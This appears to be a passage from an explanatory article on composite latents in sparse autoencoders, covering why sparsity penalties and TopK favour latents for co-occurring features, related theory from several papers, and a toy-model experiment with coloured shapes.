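# Composite Latents: When Sparse Dictionaries Encode Co-occurring Features as Single Units

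## What is a composite latent?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network in terms of parts that a person can understand one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the field's main tools, is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary, and each item is a latent. Ideally, each latent would match one property that the original network represents. A composite latent stands for two or more properties that occur together, such as "blue square", and it can appear in a dictionary even when the original network represents "blue" and "square" separately.

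Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents objects in three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A factored dictionary covers all nine objects with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and each object activates two of them. A composite dictionary uses nine latents, one per combination, and each object activates only one. Both can describe every object without error, but training that rewards having few active latents favours the composite dictionary. Adding a third attribute with three values, such as size, increases the factored dictionary from six latents to nine and the composite dictionary from nine to twenty-seven.

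### Activations, features and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which one can treat as a vector in a 512-dimensional space. Most work on SAEs assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of "feature vectors". Each property has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector adds up the directions of whatever properties are present, each scaled by its strength. On this picture the activation for a blue square is simply

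$$x = a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}$$

where $a_{\text{blue}}$ and $a_{\text{square}}$ are the directions for the colour and the shape. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The properties themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from properties to activations has to be linear, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, take care to point out.

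These properties are the network's features. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) define a feature as a concept that the model operates on, and a latent as a learned SAE direction that may or may not encode one. Older papers often use "feature" for both, which makes them hard to follow on this subject. Features are also hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without firmly committing to any, but observed that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat + car" looks like a mixture of features. A blue square is harder to classify this way, because blue squares exist in the world and might be useful for a network to detect.

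A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Networks can use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so interference is low.

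Superposition is a leading explanation for why single neurons are so hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. If features are directions that span many neurons, researchers need a way to find them.

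### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a narrow hidden layer, then tries to reconstruct the input from that layer. An SAE usually has a hidden layer wider than its input, but only a few hidden units may be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

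The encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The encoder determines when the latent is active. Several confusions about composite latents arise because what activates a latent can differ from what it adds to the reconstruction.

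Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. Only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the network under study; sparsity is a proxy for interpretability, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) remark in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

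The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active latents. But L0 changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The early SAEs instead used L1, the sum of the activation sizes. L1 has two known defects. It shrinks all activations, including the ones the reconstruction needs, and a network can lower it without becoming sparser by making activations smaller and decoder directions proportionally longer. Bricken and colleagues prevented the second problem by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

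TopK removes the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0 can never exceed $k$. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) used it in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* to train dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents, with $k$ between 32 and 128. Bolik and colleagues note that once $k$ latents are active, another can become active only if it replaces one of them, whatever the input contains. BatchTopK instead keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide limit. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient.

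None of these recipes refers to features. A latent whose decoder direction points along $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}}$ reconstructs a blue square as well as separate latents for blue and square do, with one active latent instead of two.

### Thorpe's four codes

The choice between six latents and nine is older than SAEs. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to compare how a group of neurons might represent objects, and arranged four such codes on a scale from "local" to "distributed". In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) returns to Thorpe's examples and argues that the scale conflates composition, where a code represents an object through separately represented parts, with superposition. The examples use four colours and four shapes, which give sixteen objects, and neurons that are either on or off.

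In the local code, each colour-shape pair has its own neuron, so there are sixteen neurons and each object activates one. Olah points out that although this code uses more neurons than seems necessary, it can represent any set of objects at once, such as a red circle together with a blue square. It also lets the next layer pick out specific pairs. For example, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles, by putting weight on just the two matching inputs.

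If colours and shapes have separate neurons, a later neuron cannot-use a weighted sum of them and a threshold to pick out black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. Whatever the weights on "black", "white", "circle" and "triangle", the totals for the two wanted objects add up to the same sum as the totals for the two unwanted ones, because each pair uses each weight once. The wanted objects therefore cannot both lie above a threshold while the unwanted ones both lie below it. A network whose task depends on particular combinations has a use for neurons that detect them, or for some nonlinear step that has the same effect.

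Thorpe's "semi-local" code is the compositional one. It has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, and each object activates two of them. Olah treats this code and the local code as having different features, with colours and shapes in the semi-local code and colour-shape pairs in the local one. The semi-local code makes the network easier to understand because the number of things to learn grows with the number of colours plus the number of shapes, rather than with their product.

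The dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have $2^4 = 16$ patterns, enough to give each object its own. No neuron means anything by itself. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum cannot in general pick out a colour or a shape, and the code cannot represent in-between objects, such as Olah's example of a purple square with rounded corners. The dense code also goes back to treating each colour-shape pair as a feature, so its features are sixteen unrelated items that share four neurons.

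In the mixed code, the features are again colours and shapes, but each is spread over several neurons. Neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes share neurons with other shapes. SAEs are meant for this situation, in which individual neurons are polysemantic but the direction A+B represents only green.

In these terms, a composite dictionary is a local code in the SAE's hidden layer, and a factored dictionary is a compositional code. The network may use a different code in its own activations. Each unit of a local code also responds to exactly one understandable thing, so a "blue square" latent will pass the usual inspection, in which someone checks whether the inputs that activate a latent have something in common.

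### Why composition and superposition compete

A group of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, each of the $2^n$ combinations needs its own pattern, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the neurons can represent up to $2^m$ features. For example, four neurons can represent four features that combine freely or sixteen that never occur together. Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways of allocating the same exponential volume.

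Practical codes fall somewhere in between. The eight neurons of the compositional code have 256 possible patterns, but objects with one colour and one shape produce only sixteen of them. A network can use the other 240, such as "red and green and no shape", to represent other features. This is why sparsity matters. If only a fixed number of features are ever active at once, results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that the number of features a network can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons. Recovering the features takes a nonlinear step, which in an SAE is the encoder's ReLU or TopK.

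A layer with thousands of dimensions has ample room for either six directions that add up in pairs or nine nearly perpendicular ones, so capacity alone doesn't determine how it represents the coloured shapes.

### Finding "red" where there is no red feature

Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether a property is present. In a local code of the nine objects, a probe for "red" can give a weight of one to the neurons for red circle, red square and red triangle, and zero to the other six. The probe is then right every time, but Olah warns against concluding that the code has a red feature. It doesn't have one, because the vectors for a red circle and a red square have nothing in common, whereas in a compositional code they would share the component $a_{\text{red}}$.

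A successful probe for "red" is therefore weak evidence that a "red square" latent is an artifact. The probe works if the network represents "red" and "square" separately and the SAE fused them, but it also works if the network represents nine color-shape pairs and the SAE recovered them correctly.

Bricken and colleagues met this ambiguity in a real but very small language model. Their dictionaries had hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics text and mathematics text. They had expected a compositional code, with one latent for "the" and another for physics, but they found a local one. The L1 penalty may have caused this, because local codes are sparser, but they suspected that the cause lay partly in the network itself. If the network represented "the" and physics independently, its scores for the next word would have to be the sum of a boost for words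 that follow "the" and a boost for words that occur in physics. A unit for the pair can make a sharper prediction than that sum allows. This argument parallels the one about black circles and white triangles, and it gives a concrete reason why the network itself might represent some conjunctions as single units.

### "And" versus "or"

A composite latent represents a conjunction of features, so it fires when they occur together. A latent that fires on either of two features is a different case and requires a different diagnosis.

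| Input | "blue" | "blue and square" | "blue or square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | fires | fires | fires |
| blue circle | fires | silent | fires |
| red square | silent | silent | fires |
| red circle | silent | silent | silent |

They are easy to confuse because their decoder directions can look alike, each a blend of $a_{\text{blue}}$ and $a_{\text{square}}$. Peng and colleagues use the word "molecule" for any latent whose direction is a linear combination of several basic ones, which covers both columns. Their worked example is an "or" latent. It comes from a dictionary of about 4,000 latents trained on text embeddings from a Google model, and it fires on sentences about mathematical transforms, on electrical transformers, and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. They re-expressed it as a combination of several latents from their 131,072-latent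 dictionary, including one for the film and toy franchise and one for the electrical device. The original latent could fire on a text that didn't involve all of these.

The two kinds of latent also lead to different errors. If a "blue or square" latent fires on a blue circle and adds its blended direction, the reconstruction contains some squareness that the input lacks. A "blue and square" latent avoids this error, but it can't be used to reconstruct any other object. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word, but to mention a tree standing alone, they need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. A dictionary with a conjunction latent therefore also needs either more conjunctions to cover the remaining cases, as in the nine-latent dictionary, or latents for the separate parts.

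"Or" units can also arise inside a network, for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires on A or B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. This result depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models and may not hold for the squared error of an SAE.

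If blue and square never occur apart, the two middle rows of the table never come up, so "and" and "or" describe the same behaviour. Peng and colleagues note that no method could disentangle two features that always occur together in the data. In that case, the activations provide no basis for deciding whether to call the latent composite.

### Splitting and absorption

Two other phenomena produce latents that are narrower than expected. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that became three in a wider dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and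 colleagues, 2024) describes a "starts with S" latent that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent.

Absorption depends on a hierarchy between features. The word "short" always starts with S, so the "short" latent can include the "starts with S" direction, which makes the "starts with S" latent redundant on that word. Composition can join features without a hierarchy, such as "blue" and "square", where neither implies the other. After absorption, the "starts with S" latent still exists but doesn't fire on some words that start with S, while the nine-latent dictionary has no "blue" latent at all.

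Splitting is harder to distinguish from composition. The latents for blue circle, blue square and blue triangle can be read as a three-way split of "blue", and the blue square latent can equally be read as part of a three-way split of "square". Bricken and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they compared dictionaries of different widths. Latents merged as well as split, so the refinements did not form a tree. Leask and colleagues later found latents in wider dictionaries whose decoder directions were close to those of several latents in a narrower one. To decompose them, they trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions. If we call the nearby latents in the narrower dictionary parents, a composite latent has at least two, while a latent that has only split has one.

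## Why can one latent for a pair cost less than two latents for its parts?

Take two features, "blue" and "square", whose directions $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length one. When both are present, with strengths $a$ and $b$, the activation vector is $x = au + bw$. In a factored dictionary the two latents have activations $a$ and $b$, so L0 is 2 and L1 is $a + b$. A composite latent has to point along the sum, and because its decoder direction must also have length one, that direction is

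$$d = \frac{au + bw}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

An activation of $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ then reconstructs $x$ exactly. L0 is 1, and L1 is the length of $x$. If both strengths are 1, L1 falls from 2 to about 1.41.

The reduction in L1 penalty follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The factored dictionary's penalty is proportional to the sum of the two short sides of a right triangle, and the composite latent's is proportional to the hypotenuse. The reduction is largest, at 29%, when the two features are equally strong, and falls to about 9% when one is ten times as strong as the other. L0 ignores strength, so the composite reduces it by one latent in both cases.

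Giving a pair of features its own latent can lower average L0 even if the features are uncorrelated. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider two features A and B that are either on or off. Latents for A and B have an average L0 of $p_A + p_B$. Three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" reconstruct the data equally well, with an average L0 of $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$, where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are on. The second is lower if A and B ever occur together, even by chance.

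### When the strengths vary

So far the ratio of $a$ to $b$ has been fixed. A composite latent has only one direction, and if the ratio changes from input to input, that direction is usually a little off. Suppose it is the diagonal, $(u + w)/\sqrt{2}$. The best activation is $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves a squared error of

$$a^2 + b^2 - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this error averages 1/12. The average squared length of $x$, its energy, is 2/3, so the composite latent misses 12.5% of it. But the composite latent also reduces average L1 from 1 to 0.71. Whether it lowers the total loss depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$.

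The error shrinks if the strengths rise and fall together. With a correlation of $r$ between them, the error averages $(1-r)/12$, so at $r = 0.9$ the composite misses only 1.25% of the energy. Merging therefore adds the least error for features that keep a steady ratio when they occur together, which is different from occurring together often.

### The price in latents

Composite latents reduce the number of active latents but require a larger dictionary. With $k$ attributes of $v$ values each, a factored dictionary needs $kv$ latents and a composite one needs $v^k$. Intermediate dictionaries are also possible. The table compares dictionaries for four attributes with ten values each, when every feature present has strength 1.

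| One latent for each | Latents | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| pair of values, with the attributes grouped two and two | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| full combination | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

Halving L0 from the first row to the second requires 160 extra latents, and halving it again requires another 9,800. A dictionary of limited width would therefore probably contain composites of two or three features long before it contained a latent for every complete object. The dictionary can also leave out combinations that rarely occur.

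Peng and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of saving. They assume that no input contains more than $K$ features, every set of $K$ features occurs, and feature strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, no dictionary that describes every input exactly can have a lower maximum number of active latents than the factored dictionary, and any exact dictionary with fewer latents needs at least twice as many active ones on some input. The theorem doesn't apply to coloured shapes because no object is both red and blue, and because the simplest version of that example fixes the strengths. The theorem also covers only dictionaries in which small sets of decoder directions are linearly independent. With $K$ at 2 or more, that rules out a dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", since the third direction is a combination of the other two. The result is therefore a good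 reason to expect factored dictionaries when features combine freely and the reconstruction has to be exact, but SAEs are trained on average error, over data in which some combinations are far more common than others.

### Why TopK rewards composites too

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty in their loss, so lowering the L1 norm doesn't reduce it. They limit the number of active latents instead. Suppose five features of strength 1 are present and $K$ is 4. A factored dictionary has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. If one latent covers a pair, four latents cover all five features and the error is zero. The composite makes room for another feature, which may be unrelated to the pair.

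If $K$ were 5, the factored dictionary would already have no error, so the composite would gain nothing. By contrast, the composite reduces an L1 penalty every time the pair occurs.

With a single slot and the uniformly varying strengths from above, a dictionary with separate latents for $u$ and $w$ can keep only the stronger feature, so it misses 25% of the energy on average. A dictionary with only the diagonal latent misses 12.5%, and one with all three latents misses about 4.3%.

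Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, measured the same pressure in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on an average input. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE they built by hand from the true features and held to the same L0. The trained SAE's latents mixed features together, but its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the hand-built SAE's 4.88. When they set L0 to 11, training recovered the true features.

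They also prove that, when there are too few slots, the true features are not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose that latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but has no slot. Tilting the direction of latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the error it adds on other inputs grows only as $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore reduces the total error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

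A tilted latent is a blend of features and need not represent their conjunction, but the worked example leads to one that does. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and only one latent can be active per input. Separate latents for the two features give an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent to a 60:40 mixture reduces the error to 0.154. This calculation keeps the second latent fixed on feature 2, which never occurs alone here, so that latent is of no use. If it instead points along the diagonal between the two features, it reconstructs every input that contains both, the first latent reconstructs the rest, and the error is zero. The best dictionary for this data therefore has one latent for feature 1 and one for the pair.

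### How a common pair can displace a rare feature

Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that composites can also keep other features out of the dictionary. Imagine a network with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in a roughly fixed ratio, and feature 3 is rare. Ideally, each feature would get its own latent, but an L1 penalty may instead produce latents for "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 and 2 together", and none for feature 3. The third latent would look sensible to anyone who inspected it, so the absence of feature 3 would be easy to miss.

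Till gives no formula, but with all strengths at 1 it is short. Each time the pair occurs, the composite reduces L1 by $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or 0.59. Each time feature 3 occurs, the lack of a latent adds an error of 1 and saves the $\lambda$ that an active latent would have cost. Leaving aside the way L1 shrinks activations, the pair wins the latent when

$$0.59\,\lambda\,P_{12} > (1 - \lambda)\,P_3$$

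where $P_{12}$ and $P_3$ are the probabilities of the pair and of feature 3. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the pair has to be about 15 times as common. A pair found in one input in 100 would displace a feature found in fewer than about one in 1,500.

The saving disappears if the latents for "1 alone" and "2 alone" also fire on the pair. Till therefore notes that the encoder needs inhibitory weights: the latent for "1 alone" must have a negative weight on feature 2, and the pair latent needs a threshold that neither feature reaches by itself. A reader's reply under Till's post gives weights that do the job. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths, the three activations are

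$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

When strengths are 0 or 1, exactly one latent fires on each input that contains either feature. This isn't true for other strengths. If both features are present at 0.5, no latent fires, and if feature 1 is present alone at strength 2, the pair latent fires as well. So a ReLU encoder can implement Till's scheme cleanly only when strengths hardly vary. TopK makes this easier, at least with one slot. When both features have strength 1, the diagonal pair latent has an activation of 1.41 and the other latents each have 1, so TopK selects the pair latent without any inhibitory weights.

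Till answers two objections. The first is that missing a feature raises the reconstruction error. Till replies that a rare enough feature adds too little error to matter if $\lambda$ is high. The second is that lowering $\lambda$ could recover the feature. Till replies that this risks losing the sparsity that keeps latents from becoming arbitrary mixtures. There may be no value of $\lambda$ that avoids both problems. As evidence, Till cites Bricken and colleagues, who tried a range of penalties and found feature splitting throughout. Their result is suggestive, but it supports Till's argument only if feature splitting really is composition.

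Another option is to add latents. In the toy case, a fourth latent would presumably go to feature 3 if features 1 and 2 keep a fixed ratio. If the ratio varies, the new latent may instead go to a second mixture of the common pair, with more of feature 1 than of feature 2, leaving feature 3 without a latent. In a dictionary wide enough for every common mixture and every rare feature, the features would be hard to find among combinations with only slightly different meanings. Another reader thought too much splitting was still better than too little, because researchers can trace circuits through split features. Till replied that they can't trace a rare feature at all if it has no latent.

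### Exact conditions for displacement

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out a smaller version of the problem exactly. They have three on-off features, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and a dictionary of two latents, both of which may be active at once. There is no sparsity penalty. Suppose that the best dictionary of single features represents $j$ and $k$. Replacing it with latents for "$i$ and $j$" and "$j$ alone" lowers the error exactly when

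$$p_{ij} > p_k + p_{ik} + p_{jk}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that exactly the named features are present. In words, $k$ loses its latent if the pair occurs without $k$ more often than $k$ occurs without the complete pair. Here a shortage of latents produces Till's displacement without an L1 term.

The dictionary can also keep $k$ and add $i$ to the latent for $j$. This helps when $p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$, that is, when more than half of the inputs containing $j$ also contain $i$. Two independent features that are each present 80% of the time meet this condition. Two features that are each present 1% of the time, and together 0.4% of the time, do not, despite a correlation of about 0.4. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence drives merging and that correlation is at best a proxy for joint occurrence.

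The toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* seem to conflict with this result. With five features and an L0 slightly too low, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that mixing grew with the correlation and vanished when the correlation was zero. The results likely differ because Mencattini and colleagues set the decoder's offset, $b_d$, to zero. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent matched one feature cleanly, and the offset pointed in the direction of the other, with a magnitude of 0.2, equal to the probability that the second feature was present. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, leaving the latents to capture only what depends on the correlation.

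In the same experiments, when the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the single latent tilted towards the second, picking up about a quarter as much of it as of the first. Raising the L1 penalty didn't remove the tilt, because the tilt never made the latent fire more often. So in a narrow dictionary, a feature without its own latent may still be present in small amounts in the latents for the features it usually occurs with.

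### Where extra latents go

Till's reply about width depends on how much a dictionary gains from a second, third or tenth mixture of the same common pair. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the latents as a budget to be divided among features. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, training should minimise

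$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

with the total number of latents fixed. For on-off features one latent each is enough, so a wider dictionary adds features in order of frequency and rare ones get their turn. But some features take a range of values in several dimensions, and these can go on absorbing latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling slowly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved like this, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

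Their model assigns each latent to one feature, so it has no composites. But two features that occur together in varying proportions trace an arc in the plane of $u$ and $w$, and the same arithmetic applies to dividing that arc among latents.

They also found that when the points varied in length (between 0.5 and 2) as well as direction, the SAEs stopped dividing up the space after roughly two latents per dimension, which counts against Till's worry. This fits the problem with the inhibitory encoder, where a threshold that picks out the right mixture at one strength fails at another. If the features in language models vary in strength, as seems likely, SAEs may use only one or two extra latents for a common pair. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale.

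### Till's reading of "the" in mathematical prose

Till applies the argument to the many latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in different contexts. In their dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to "the" in mathematical prose. In their dictionary of 16,384, one responded to "the" in mathematics, especially complex analysis, and another to "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network has many finely distinguished features, and that a latent in a smaller dictionary covers several of them.

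Till thinks a few nearly perpendicular features would be enough for this to happen, such as "the word is 'the'", "mathematical prose", "physics writing", "topology" and "abstract algebra". A narrow dictionary would use one latent for the most common combination, "the" in mathematical prose, and a wider one could include three-way combinations that add topology or algebra. If such combinations covered nearly all the contexts in which "the" appears, the dictionary wouldn't need a separate latent for "the".

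This also explains why the latents form geometric clusters. The latents for "the" with mathematics and "the" with physics share one of their two parts, so if the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine of the angle between the latents is 1/2. For two three-way combinations that share both "the" and mathematics, the cosine is 2/3. Clusters would therefore tighten as combinations got longer, even though the underlying features were unrelated.

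Both accounts predict clusters and finer distinctions at greater width, so we can't use those observations to tell which is correct. The accounts differ on whether the direction for "the" in mathematics is the sum of two directions that the network also uses separately. Till suggested looking for those separate directions by penalising overlap between decoder directions during training.

### Counting bits instead of latents

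An active latent adds one to L0 whether the dictionary has ten latents or ten million. Another reply to Till's post describes the extreme case, in which unlimited width and data allow each input to have its own latent. Reconstruction and sparsity would then be perfect, but the dictionary would reveal nothing about the structure of the data.

A natural correction is to count the bits needed to say which latents are active. For the nine coloured shapes, naming 2 latents out of 6 takes $\log_2 15 = 3.91$ bits, and naming 1 out of 9 takes $\log_2 9 = 3.17$. The composite dictionary needs fewer bits only because it lists just the pairs that can occur, while 6 of the 15 pairs in the first count are impossible, being two colours or two shapes. If the code for separate latents also assumes that every object has one colour and one shape, it needs $\log_2 3$ bits for each, again 3.17 in total.

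Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length as a general criterion for judging SAEs. For a dictionary of $D$ latents, they estimate the cost of one activation vector as at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation size. They leave out the cost of describing the dictionary itself, because it doesn't grow with the amount of data. For an existing SAE on the language model GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and 65 active at a time, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token at $B = 7$. Sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens needs about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently from multiplying by 7 where the formula adds 7.) So the ordinary SAE is the shortest of the three on either figure.

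Under the formula, a composite dictionary can need fewer bits than a factored one. With $B = 7$, the coloured shapes take about 19 bits in the factored dictionary and 10 in the composite one. Most of the gap is the 7 bits for a second activation size. If the two strengths move together, those bits are redundant. If they vary independently, the composite dictionary uses fewer bits only because it discards one of the strengths.

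Their on-off example gives a more useful prediction. They encode each latent separately and count its entropy, the average number of bits needed to report whether it is on. Three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" always have a lower L0 than two latents for A and B, but they take fewer bits only if A and B are sufficiently correlated. Suppose that A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. If they were independent, they would coincide by chance on 1% of inputs, which is too rare for a separate latent for the pair to save bits. It starts to do so when they coincide on about 2.5%.

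Even this remaining preference depends on encoding the latents separately. If the code for B can depend on whether A is present, both dictionaries take the same number of bits, since they describe the same four possibilities. Ayonrinde and colleagues use such codes for hierarchies. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only if there is an animal, always takes fewer bits than having one latent for birds and another for all other animals, although it raises L0.

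Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and computed a description length for each. The widest and sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest and densest had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. They used description length only to choose among SAEs already trained in the usual way, so the experiment doesn't show what training SAEs to minimize description length would produce.

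## What did the first toy experiment show?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used a toy network with features they had chosen themselves. Their post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, appeared three weeks after Till's and tested Till's prediction about what training should favor. The network was small enough that its activations could be plotted in two dimensions. Their SAEs mostly learned pairs of features. In the comments, readers disputed whether pairs were the wrong answer, and Anders accepted some of their objections. Later papers cite the post, including *Tree SAE* (2026), which is about learning hierarchies of latents.

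### Four features in two dimensions

Anders and colleagues based their data on Olah's coloured shapes. The features have no names, but for clarity we call one pair blue and red and the other square and circle. Every input has one colour and one shape, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature present has a strength drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

The network is the small model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. It compresses the four feature strengths into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

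$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $h$ is the two-dimensional activation vector. An SAE trained on this network takes only $h$ as input.

After training, the network stored each set as a pair of opposite directions, with the two pairs perpendicular. On a map, blue would point east, red west, square north and circle south. A blue square with strengths $a$ and $b$ would then be the point $(a, b)$, in the north-east.

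Anders and colleagues were surprised to see superposition here, since it usually requires rare features and each of these features is present half the time. But this arrangement causes no interference, because blue and red never occur together. When blue is present with strength $a$, the output for red receives $-a$, which the ReLU turns into zero.

They trained SAEs with four latents on these activations, using an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one. They tried five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five penalty weights $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 1. Each SAE trained on 128 million activation vectors. A factored dictionary would have latents pointing north, south, east and west, while a composite one would have latents pointing north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. The two dictionaries are the same size, and rotating one by 45 degrees gives the other.

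### Three kinds of data

In one version of the data, the colour and the shape always had equal strength. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs on this version from different random starts, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a $\lambda$ of 0.3. All five learned latents that pointed between the feature directions, and only one had any latent for a true feature. Other learning rates and penalties didn't solve the problem. The researchers admitted that this dataset was contrived, because balanced pairs are probably a more natural description of it than colours and shapes.

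They then made the two strengths independent, so that an object could be strongly blue and faintly square. The SAEs learned the composites more cleanly than before, with latents on the diagonals at nearly every setting. Some SAEs trained with a high learning rate and a low $\lambda$ found single features, but others with the same settings found composites and had a lower loss.

Finally, they let features occur alone. In the version they plotted, 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape, and the strengths were again independent. Blue was alone on 60% of the inputs that contained it. The SAEs learned true features more often than before, and some of the runs with the lowest loss now contained them. But composites were still common, and no choice of learning rate or $\lambda$ reliably avoided them. The SAEs also didn't reliably avoid composites when 50% of inputs had a single feature.

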